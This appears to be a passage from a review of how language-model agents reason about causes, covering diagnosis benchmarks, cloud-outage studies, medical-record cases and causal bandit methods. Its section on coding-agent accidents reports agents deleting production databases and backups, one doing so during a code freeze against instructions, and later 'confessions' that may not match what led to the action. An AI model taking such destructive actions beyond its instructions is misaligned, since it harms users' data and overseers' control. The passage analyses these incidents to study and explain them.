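Gogleva and colleagues then investigated why diagnoses were wrong, using 420 sessions on 60 organisms of varying difficulty. Too little exploration did not explain the errors. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, but within each model, longer sessions were no more successful than shorter ones (26% correct against 29%).

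Missing evidence did not seem to explain the agents' errors either. The researchers simulated every possible fault and every permitted intervention. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial traits. In 39, other faults also fitted, but experiments could rule them out. In the remaining seven, no experiment could distinguish the true fault from at least one rival. Agents did about equally badly in the first two groups, with 31% and 30% correct.

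Agents often failed to use evidence they had. In organisms with a rival fault that an experiment could rule out, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. Because agents ran so many experiments, 91% of the relevant sessions still included at least one discriminating result before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. Agents typically ran 16 more experiments after the first such result, so it came early enough to use.

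The 91% counts every session in which a result separated the true fault from at least one rival, even if the agent went on to name a different rival. In the paper's main example, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results were closer to what would be expected from the true fault, but none met the researchers' threshold for a decisive result. The agent named G008 anyway, and its repair worked.

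The simulations also used each organism's true wiring, which the agent doesn't know. Gogleva and colleagues show that someone who knew the wiring could have identified the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. An agent has to learn both the wiring and the fault from 31 experiments, which may not provide enough evidence.

### Predicting what each cause implies

To find out where the reasoning breaks down, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models evidence from earlier sessions, with less and less help:

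| What the model received | Correct answers, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| One result, two candidate faults, and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| A full log, two candidate faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| A full log and two candidate faults | 51–74% |
| A full log only | 37–77% |

The models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a log of about 22 experiments. They did much worse when they had to work out what each candidate fault would cause, and some scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates. They also had trouble recognising inconclusive results. When both faults would produce almost the same outcome, the models usually picked the one whose predicted outcome was closer to the result, and only 30% to 53% of their answers were correct.

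Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is predicting what each possible cause implies. Their experiment supports this, but it does not show whether the models failed to reason or lacked knowledge. The supplied predictions came from the network's true wiring, so they gave the models new information as well as saving them work. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a network of 20 genes. Qwen 3.5 named the right fault from the log alone in 77% of cases but picked it out of two candidates in only 53%, which is odd because narrowing the choice to two should not have made the task harder.

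The models were fairly good at prediction overall. During the original sessions, Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 92% of traits for combinations of changes it had not tried. As in CausaLab, an agent could predict how the system it was working with would behave without knowing why. Diagnosing a fault also requires predicting how the system would behave if the fault were somewhere else.

### Testing a cause in both directions

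In every model, the agent diagnosed the fault correctly more often when it had both raised and lowered the component at fault. It was right in 71% of those sessions, compared with 4% when it had changed the component in only one direction and none when it had never changed it. Biologists use the same kind of contrast when they compare switching a gene off with switching it on.

Testing a suspected gene in both directions may well be useful. Raising a gene that is stuck high should change nothing, so raising and lowering it could reveal more than either test alone. But the figures show only an association. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely both to test it thoroughly and to name it, so its suspicion would be a common cause, as load was for restarts and recoveries. Gogleva and colleagues make the same point. They could check whether the practice helps by telling randomly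 chosen agents to test their suspects in both directions. Thorough testing doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the agent that blamed G008 had also tested its suspect thoroughly.

### What small invented worlds can show

Researchers know every cause in these tests, so they can show that an agent predicted or repaired something for the wrong reasons, which records from practice rarely allow. Invented names appear to matter less than one might expect. Gogleva and colleagues report that the LUCA team compared invented gene names with real ones in 320 sessions and found no effect.

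The scores will date quickly because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models than those in the three benchmarks. On the blicket test, for example, leading models struggled with the AND rule in early 2025, but about a year later Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard game. The lasting finding is that success at a task and knowledge of its causes need separate tests, because both weak and strong models showed one without the other.

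In some ways these worlds are harder than real ones. An engineer with a failing web service can read its source code and already knows roughly what a restart does. An agent that can write programs could also run PC itself, but Deb and colleagues gave their models only a few statistical tools. Their comparison therefore tests what a model can work out mostly by itself.

In other ways the tests are much easier. The agent usually has a complete list of the variables, although a quarter of the genes are hidden in LUCA's hardest organisms. Most of the worlds have little or no noise, and in the blicket tests noise cancelled the benefit of scaffolding. No experiment does damage, so the agent never has to decide whether what it might learn is worth the risk.

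The benchmarks also leave out the kind of confounding that made the operators' log misleading. Deb and colleagues exclude all hidden confounders. CausaLab's hidden disturbance changes at random after each intervention, so it adds noise to the results but does not make a harmful action look helpful. An agent could therefore do well on all of these benchmarks and still wrongly conclude from the operators' log that restarts work.

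## Records from practice: software faults, medicine and agent accidents

Researchers have also tested how well language-model agents diagnose failures in real cloud software. A large web application usually consists of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* that a failure in one part can cascade through others, so the symptoms may appear far from the cause.

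Suppose a payment service gets order details from an order service, which reads them from a database. If the database's disk slows down, the order service has to wait, and after a few seconds the payment service times out and reports an error. Requests travel from the payment service towards the database, but the effects of the fault spread in the opposite direction. The payment service may raise dozens of alarms while the database, which is slow but still working, raises none. Restarting the payment service would not fix the slow disk.

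*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test incident in which a disk fault on a storage node showed up only as slow responses elsewhere in the system. The agent blamed an advertising service and never examined the storage nodes. The advertising service was always noisy, so a comparison with the period before the fault would have counted against that diagnosis.

### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

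Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, built 754 test cases from 57 types of fault, ranging from wrong port numbers to memory leaks. They caused each fault in a running system, checked that it produced the intended failure, and saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools. An agent gets a description of the failure and chooses which tools to run on which components. Agents that make the same choice get the same saved output, so differences in score don't come from differences in the incident.

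A diagnosis counts as correct if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. The researchers tested 11 models on two demonstration applications. On OnlineBoutique, which has 11 microservices, GLM-5.1 had the best accuracy at 0.78, and the average for all models was 0.59. On TrainTicket, which has 41 microservices, GPT-5 had the best accuracy at 0.68, and the average was 0.49.

These scores depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose to include. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases were slowdowns that the researchers induced while every component appeared healthy, and the best model solved only 29% of them. A company whose failures were mostly of this kind could expect GPT-5 to solve far fewer than 68% of them.

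Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had collected enough evidence for their answers. For each case, annotators listed the facts that would establish the cause, allowing for different ways of establishing it. In one case, the shipping service in OnlineBoutique was set to find programs labelled "shipping_service", but the programs were labelled "shippingservice". The agent saw this setting and saw that the service had found no programs, and it correctly reported a mismatch, but it never checked the programs' labels.

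GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket. These cases made up almost half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique and more than two fifths on TrainTicket. It rarely collected complete evidence and then gave a wrong diagnosis (3.9% and 1.5% of cases), while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases.

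The annotators might have overlooked valid ways of reaching the answer, so Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault and the agent had guessed. Only five had reached the answer in a valid way that the annotators had missed.

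An experienced engineer might also recognise a fault from its error message. Such guesses are often right, but they rely on the message and the fault continuing to occur together. For repairing the system, knowing what both labels are is more useful than knowing that they differ.

The software around the model greatly affected how thoroughly it investigated. With a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, GLM-5.1 completed the evidence in 38% of TrainTicket cases and diagnosed 55% correctly. In Codex, a coding tool that manages longer investigations, the same model completed the evidence in 81% and diagnosed 67% correctly. Codex used about 205,000 tokens per case, compared with 129,000 for the simple loop. Another coding tool, OpenCode, used 361,000 tokens and did slightly worse than Codex on both measures, so using more tokens did not guarantee better results.

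Agents can also create misleading evidence. If an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, the connection fails, and the agent may mistake this failure for a symptom of the fault it is investigating.

Agents in Cloud-OpsBench can only observe and cannot restart a component or change a setting to see what happens, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would choose a good experiment. Each case also has a single fault, and Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the tools could reveal all the necessary facts. In a real outage, several things may have gone wrong at once and the decisive log may not exist.

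### How investigations go wrong

Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 investigations from ten set-ups, each run on the same 500 TrainTicket incidents. Nine set-ups used the model Qwen3.5-Plus in different agent frameworks, and their accuracy at naming the faulty service ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%. The tenth replaced Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the ThinkDepth.ai framework, which raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%.

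The researchers had also worked out each fault's path to the service that raised the alarm. With Qwen, accuracy generally fell as this path got longer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Qwen, it found 89.5% of causes two steps away but 57.1% of those five steps away. With Sonnet, accuracy showed no such decline.

Agents could find the faulty service without understanding how the fault had spread. Even when the diagnosis was correct, no set-up's account of the links between services had an average F1 above 0.67. Similarly, in CausaLab, GPT-5.2-high made good predictions from poor causal graphs.

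To find out why diagnoses failed, two of the researchers read all 154 failed investigations by ThinkDepth.ai. Agents had never gathered the decisive evidence, had misread it, or had reasoned without regard to it. These are some of the specific errors, and one investigation could contain several:

| Error | Share of Sonnet's 50 failures | Share of Qwen's 104 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the link between the supposed cause and its effect | 54.0% | 68.3% |
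| Never compared the incident with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly without asking whether it was a symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the service that sent a request with the one that received it | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early guess despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

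Trusting the loudest anomaly accounts for a larger share of Sonnet's failures than of Qwen's, but Sonnet failed less often. The researchers found this error in 21 of Sonnet's 500 investigations and 34 of Qwen's. They read only the failures at this stage, so some successful investigations may have contained it too.

Errors common among failures may not have caused them, so Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a tool designed to prevent these errors, and tested whether it improved diagnoses. Before the investigation, DiagGuard gives the agent a profile of the available data and has it go through a list of checks. When the agent drafts an answer, DiagGuard prompts it to reconcile the answer with the evidence it has gathered.

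Accuracy rose in all 14 set-ups, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. But twelve of the set-ups had only 57 incidents each, so the smallest gain was two more correct diagnoses. The largest gain was for a system that had diagnosed only two of the 57 correctly without help.

A test with 400 other incidents, repeated five times, is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, although the agent used 80% more tokens. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version with the checks but without the data profile used even more tokens and gained only 4.1 points.

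In the set-ups with 57 incidents, DiagGuard reduced the average number of different errors per investigation from 1.94 to 1.39. Agents misinterpreted measurements no less often (11.8% before, 13.6% after). Lu and colleagues suggest that the tool may help agents gather evidence without fully correcting how they interpret it.

### Reports of real outages

Researchers deliberately caused the faults in both of these studies. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) instead collected 950 incident reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian had published after real outages. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, gave models each report's title and a summary, and asked for the cause and a mitigation.

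For five and a half hours in July 2022, for example, Google customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. One model's diagnosis was a failure of the upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This mostly restated the symptom, but it scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the engineers' explanation because both used phrases such as "file upload".

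Tran and colleagues therefore checked 375 predicted causes by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models. They judged 26.4% to be correct, and most of these lacked detail. Only seven of the 375 matched the engineers' explanation precisely.

Many summaries may not contain enough information to identify a cause, so the low score does not show that the models reason badly about causes. A broken database and a misconfigured load balancer can both stop file uploads, and the models had no tools to find out which was responsible. It is more worrying that they declined to answer for lack of evidence in only 16 of the 375 cases. An agent that names a cause on so little evidence could send an engineer to the wrong component.

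The 26.4% covers only published outages of five cloud systems, and only those described in enough detail for researchers to extract a cause, so it is also not an error rate for cloud companies that use AI. The published explanations may also leave out contributing causes.

### Medical records

A well-known case from medicine shows that a pattern a model learns from records can be true but dangerous to act on. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients.

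In an invented example, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die without intensive care, but hospitals send them all to intensive care and only 5% die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% death rate for patients with asthma, half the rate for other patients. If a hospital sends patients with asthma home because of that prediction, their death rate rises to 20%.

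The model's estimate of P(death | asthma) is statistically sound under the hospitals' existing policy, but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). More records would not help here, because they would contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

The researchers noticed the rule because that model's rules were easy to read. Their neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule, or others like it, without anybody noticing. The case therefore shows how such a mistake can arise, but not how often one has harmed patients.

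The other case is a dispute over treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to learn a policy for giving fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the policy's recommendations.

This comparison was not randomised. Doctors may depart from the recommended dose because a patient looks unusually ill, and the patient may then die of the illness rather than the dose. Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised this concern in 2019 in guidelines for such research, where they asked researchers to consider whether the learner has access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

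They also warned that a large set of records may contain very few patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. If a patient's treatment involves ten decisions, and doctors agree with the policy half the time, fewer than one patient in a thousand would have received the recommended treatment throughout. A randomised trial with enough patients would avoid both problems.

### Accidents with coding agents

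When a coding agent destroys something valuable, it may have misunderstood the situation, disobeyed an instruction, or had permissions it should never have had. Showing that a mistaken belief was involved requires a record of what the agent believed before it acted. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, provides an unusually good example of such a record.

Grigorev runs a platform for online courses. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list, called a state file, of the resources it manages. The accident unfolded in four steps:

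1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no record of existing resources and began to create new ones. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, and the agent correctly explained what had happened.
2. He told the agent to identify the duplicates so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
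3. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
4. The agent then said that it would use the command "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be cleaner. The command deleted the course platform and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

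The agent had diagnosed the original problem correctly but was wrong about what its own action would do. Its plan made sense for the state file it had started with, not the one it had just put in place. Terraform can list what a command would delete before running it, so a quick check would have exposed the mistake.

According to Fortune (2026), the root cause was a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the live platform. If the old state file had stayed on the old computer, the same command would have deleted only the resources that Terraform had created that evening.

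Permissions also played a part. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him, reports that the agent was running in a mode that skipped permission checks. He had also put both projects in one Terraform set-up against the agent's advice. Despite the agent's mistake, he could have prevented the loss by reviewing the list of deletions himself. Amazon's support staff recovered the database about 24 hours later, and Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself.

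A smaller accident in July 2025 also seems to have involved a false belief. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page summarises a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who had asked Google's coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent reportedly carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

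If the report is accurate, the sequence of commands shows the mistake without an explanation from the agent. The agent assumed that an action had succeeded because it had tried it, which resembles self-delusion. It had not misdiagnosed a fault. Looking for the folder before moving anything would have corrected the belief.

The best-known accident of that month is weaker evidence of a misread cause. Nolan (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing without human approval. The agent later said that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. It may have taken the empty results to mean that the database was broken or already empty, but only that later explanation suggests this, whereas it is much better established that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

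The agent was also wrong about the consequences of its actions. According to Vanlightly, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the database, but Lemkin tried and got his data back.

A similar problem affects the PocketOS accident of April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, founder of the small software company, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent later said it had guessed instead of checking and had not understood how storage worked across the company's test and live systems.

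That would be a mistaken belief about the effect of an action. But a language model explaining an accident has already seen the outcome and the user's complaint, so it can write a plausible confession whether or not the confession describes what led to the action. Crane put more weight on permissions. The agent's access token worked across both systems, a single request could erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

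These accidents show that agents can do serious damage, and Grigorev's shows that a wrong belief about an action can contribute to it. They don't show how often this happens. Nobody has published how many times agents ran similar commands safely, and people are much more likely to report a deleted database than a pointless restart. Estimating the frequency would require complete logs of such commands, including the uneventful ones, with the reason the agent gave before each.

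## Trials of causal inference on confounded records

Before its first action, an agent may have only a log that it has reason to distrust. In the restart example, the agent doesn't know what the operators could see when they made decisions. It can still learn from the log without fully trusting it. It can work out how misleading the log could be, look for actions that are safe across that range, and use the log to shorten its own experiments.

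### Bounds that need no assumption about the confounder

The operators' log limits recovery to between 35% and 85% if the agent always restarts the service, and to between 25% and 75% if it never does. These figures are examples of what Bareinboim and colleagues call natural bounds, which Charles Manski published in 1990. For an action x and a result y that either happens or does not,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

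Here P(x, y) is the share of all recorded cases with action x and outcome y, and 1 − P(x) is the share with a different action. Narrowing these bounds requires more data or further assumptions.

The effect of restarting is the difference between the two recovery rates. It lies between 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40 and 0.85 − 0.25 = +0.60, so restarting could lower the recovery rate by up to 40 percentage points or raise it by up to 60. With two actions and a yes-or-no result, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show that one action is better, however one-sided the log looks.

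An agent that has to act anyway can try to limit its worst-case regret, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a rule for doing so. The agent takes the better action if the bounds show which one that is, and otherwise it randomises. Suppose it restarts with probability p. It loses 60(1 − p) points if restarting has the best effect consistent with the log, and 40p points if restarting has the worst. These losses are equal at p = 0.6, where the worst-case loss is 24 points, compared with 40 if the agent always restarts and 60 if it never does.

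Restarting actually hurts by ten points, so the randomising agent loses six points per failure. But its random choices are also an experiment that would eventually reveal the true rates.

### Limiting the strength of the confounder

An agent can get narrower bounds only by assuming something about the confounder. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) assumes that hidden facts change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). The odds of a restart in the operators' log are 1 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds in any particular case, given everything relevant the operators knew, were between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1.

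This limits how unrepresentative the restarted cases can be. With no confounding, each of the 500 restarted cases stands for one of the 500 cases that the operators left alone. If Γ is 2, it stands for between half a case and two cases. The 150 failed restarts then stand for between 75 and 300 of the cases left alone, so between 200 and 425 of those would have recovered after a restart. Adding the 350 recorded recoveries gives 550 to 775 per 1,000 failures. The same calculation for other values of Γ gives these ranges:

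| Γ | Recovery if always restarting | Recovery if never restarting | Effect of restarting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| 1.5 | 62.5–75% | 41.7–58.3% | +4.2 to +33.3 |
| 2 | 55–77.5% | 37.5–62.5% | −7.5 to +40 |
| 4 | 43.8–81.3% | 31.3–68.8% | −25 to +50 |
| No limit | 35–85% | 25–75% | −40 to +60 |

An agent cannot determine the right value of Γ from the log. Operators restarted 80% of low-load cases and 20% of high-load cases, so load changed the odds of a restart by a factor of 4. An agent that assumed a limit of 1.5 would conclude that restarting helps by at least four points, when it actually hurts by ten. Kallus and Zhou discuss checking how much each measured variable changes the odds of treatment to guide the choice of Γ. This works only if the hidden variables are no more influential than the measured ones.

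Given a value of Γ, their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. If no policy is sure to improve on the baseline, the method keeps it. The operators' own recovery rate of 60% is a convenient baseline because the log shows it directly. With Γ at 4, recovery could be as low as 44% if the agent always restarts and 31% if it never does, so the agent should let the operators continue. This is safe, but recovery is five percentage points lower than if the agent never restarted. With Γ at 1.5, the agent would take over, expecting at least 62.5% recovery, but would get only 55%.

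A different kind of assumption can identify the effect exactly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses instrumental variables, which influence the action but affect the result only through it. In airline records, for example, holidays raise both ticket prices and sales, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change prices without changing demand.

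The web service's staff rota might serve as an instrument. Suppose one shift restarts the service in 40% of failures and another in 60%, and both face the same mix of load. Recovery would be 61% on the first shift and 59% on the second. A 20-point increase in restarting therefore lowers recovery by two points, which correctly implies that a restart lowers the chance of recovery by ten points. But an agent would need about 19,000 logged failures for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference, compared with about 750 for a randomised trial of restarting. The estimate would also be wrong if one shift were better at repairs in other ways. Shao warns that real data may not satisfy the strong assumptions behind such methods.

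### A check against a randomised trial

Researchers can rarely check a policy learned from confounded records against a randomised trial of the same treatment. Kallus and Zhou could, because the Women's Health Initiative had run both an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so dangerously among treated women that the investigators stopped the treatment early. A common explanation for the difference is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits.

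Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study, then used data on 13,594 women in the trial to estimate how well those policies would work. They measured success by systolic blood pressure, and subtracted a bonus from the score of every treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. The results depended on the size of this bonus:

- With a small bonus, treatment was bad for almost everybody. Their method treated nobody, while standard methods that ignore hidden confounding did harm.
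- With a bonus of about 0.7 to 1 point, treatment helped some women and hurt others. The standard methods still did worse than treating nobody, but the new method did better for moderate values of Γ.
- With a larger bonus, treatment was good for almost everybody. The new method was too cautious and did worse than a standard one.

The confounding and the randomisation were real, but the bonus was invented, and the outcome was blood pressure instead of heart disease. The choice of Γ is a bigger problem, because the trial data showed which values led to an improvement, but a hospital with only the observational records would have had to guess.

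Simulations can hide this problem. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports that its method performed best as confounding became stronger. But the researchers raised the method's Γ in step with the true strength of the simulated confounding, so the test shows how well the method works when the right value is known. It doesn't show what happens when someone guesses too low.

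### Speeding up experiments with a doubtful log

Confounded records can also help an agent that can experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues call the task of combining the two causal offline-to-online learning. They build on UCB, an algorithm that scores each action by its estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest score. The simplest way to use old records is to treat them as if they came from the agent's own experiments. In a simulation of their clinic, where treatment 1 looks better in the records but treatment 0 is actually better, an agent that did this with 5,000 records learned much more slowly than one that ignored the records. Its estimates stayed biased for most of the next 10,000 patients.

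Their alternative uses the records only to calculate the natural bounds. If an action's score falls outside its bounds, the agent moves it to the nearest bound. Suppose treatment 1 cures only patients with an age below 0.1. The agent can then calculate from the records that it would cure between 10% and 30% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 0% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the agent can't choose between the treatments from the records alone. But treatment 0 cures 40%, and once the agent's own results show that it cures more than 30%, the agent can reject treatment 1 without testing it. In the simulation, the agent settled on treatment 0 almost immediately.

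The theoretical guarantee improves just as sharply. If the better treatment cures a share Δ more of the patients, ordinary UCB loses at most this many cures over T patients:

8 log(T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

When the records rule out the worse treatment, the first term disappears. For Δ = 0.3 and 10,000 patients, the limit on lost cures falls from about 247 to 1.3. If treatment 1 instead cures patients whose age is below 0.3, the upper bound on its cure rate is 50%, which is above the 40% for treatment 0, so the records neither help nor harm.

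The restart log would not help either. Failed restarts make up 15% of it, so the upper bound for restarting is 85%, well above the 65% the agent could get by leaving the service alone. Failed restarts would have to make up more than 35% of the log to rule out restarting.

An agent can also check the log against the results of its own actions. If 70% of the operators' restarts worked but only 55% of the agent's do, then either something hidden influenced the operators' choices or conditions have changed. With a large log, the agent would need only about 80 restarts to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

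### Choosing where to intervene

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Standard algorithms treat the arms as unrelated. In a causal bandit, each arm is an intervention on the same causal system, so the agent can use what it learns from one arm to predict the rewards of others. This matters because the number of arms grows quickly with the number of variables. If an agent can set each of ten on-off variables to either value or leave it alone, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arms.

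Setting as many variables as possible can be harmful as well as wasteful. Suppose a router sends each job to one of two machines. There are two equally common kinds of job, and each kind succeeds only on its own machine. The router can tell the kinds apart but the agent can't. The agent can put the router in normal mode or in a reversed mode that sends every job to the wrong machine. It can also bypass the router and pick the machine itself.

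In normal mode, every job succeeds. If the agent picks the machines, half the jobs fail no matter how long it experiments, because its choice no longer depends on the kind of job. Setting both the mode and the machine doesn't help.

The causal graph for this system is mode → machine → success, with the kind of job as a hidden confounder of machine and success. Bareinboim and colleagues analyse a graph of this form and show that an agent can discard many arms before collecting any data:

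- Setting both the mode and the machine has the same result as setting the machine alone, because the mode affects success only through the machine.
- Doing nothing cannot beat the best mode, because its success rate is an average of the rates for the two modes.

This reduces nine arms to four, two for the mode and two for the machine. The graph does not show which of these is best. In another system with the same graph, one machine might be better for every job, and the agent should then pick that machine itself.

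Their general method keeps a set of variables only if setting it could be the best choice in some model that fits the graph. They tested this in a simulated system with five variables, three of which the agent could set. The table shows the agent's total regret after 10,000 rounds:

| Arms the agent considered | Total regret |
|---|---|
| Every combination | 656 |
| Without redundant combinations | 467 |
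| Only sets that could be best | 359 |
| The same sets, with data shared between arms | 281 |

The agent had the correct graph, so the experiment does not show what happens when the graph is wrong. In the router example, an agent whose graph left out the kind of job would conclude that only the machine was worth setting. It would rule out setting the router's mode without trying it, and would never get more than half the jobs right.

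### Causal bandits with an uncertain graph

Records often narrow the graph to a class of Markov equivalent graphs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case that keeps the sets of variables that could be best in at least one of the remaining graphs. It also uses data from other environments to bound an arm's reward, so the agent can discard some arms without trying them. The paper corrects some theorems, algorithms and proofs in Park and Lee's earlier publications. Such errors can mislead an agent that relies on a theorem to discard actions permanently.

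Other algorithms start without a graph. Their guarantees limit how fast total regret grows with the number of rounds, T:

- For systems with linear effects, *Linear Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that not knowing the graph adds a cost that depends on the graph's size but not on T. It also multiplies the remaining regret, because the agent identifies each variable's direct causes imperfectly.
- Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions*, allow nonlinear effects whose form the agent does not know. Their limit grows in proportion to dᴸ⁻¹√T, where d is the largest number of direct causes of any variable and L is the length of the longest causal path. With three direct causes, lengthening the longest path from four to six raises the limit ninefold.
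- Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs*, combine records with the agent's experiments by back-door adjustment. Their guarantee depends much less on the number of arms than those of standard bandit methods, and they extend it to systems with hidden confounders. In simulations, their algorithm had substantially lower regret than existing ones.

Learning the causal graph may not be worthwhile. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) proves a lower limit on regret by counting how often an agent has to try settings with low rewards. An agent that runs a live service might therefore do better to look for a good action directly, even if it never learns why that action works.

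An agent can also learn faster by observing what happens between its action and the reward. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing among doctors. After each choice, the agent sees which treatment the doctor prescribed and whether the patient recovered. If the doctor affects recovery only through the treatment, the agent can pool results for the same treatment across all the doctors. In the paper's experiments, pooling reduced the number of trials needed to find the best doctor. The method would mislead an agent if some doctors also gave better aftercare.

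### The greedy casino

Hidden confounding can make even a randomised trial a poor guide to action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers are drunk half the time and machines blink half the time, and together these determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and it sets the chances of winning accordingly:

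| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Gambler's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so inspectors run a randomised trial in which they assign each gambler to a machine by coin toss. Each machine pays out in 30% of the trial's games, so the casino passes.

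A gambler can win 45% of the time by always playing the machine they are not inclined to play, even though the choice of machine appears to make no difference in both the records and the trial. This works because the inclination carries information about drunkenness and blinking, although the gambler is aware of neither. Among gamblers inclined towards machine 1, half are in the first row of the table and half in the last, so machine 2 would pay out (50% + 40%)/2 = 45% of the time.

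A gambler could work this out from the records and the trial together. In the trial, machine 2 pays out 30% of the time. Half of these players were inclined towards it anyway, and the records show that they win 15% of the time. The other half must therefore win 45% of the time to make the average 30%. (An example in the 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues gives the trial's payout as 15%, but its own table and the original paper both give 30%.)

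Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 games, repeated 1,000 times, with three versions of Thompson sampling. They also tried a second casino, where machine 1 looked better in the records (40% against 15%) and machine 2 looked slightly better in a trial (37.5% against 35%). The table gives average regret, in lost wins:

| Version | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
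| Uses the inclination as an ordinary input | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts from the records and favours the leading machine | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement came from simply recording the inclination. After that, a standard algorithm could learn when to go against it.

In the version of the web service where restarts help by ten points at low load and hurt by ten at high load, a randomised trial would find 55% recovery with or without a restart, and an agent might conclude that the choice doesn't matter. But it would find a difference if it asked the operators before each coin toss what they would do. When they wanted to restart, restarting the service would lead to 70% recovery and leaving it alone to 64%. When they didn't, restarting would lead to 40% and leaving it alone to 46%. Following the operators' choices would give 58% recovery, the same rate they reach themselves.

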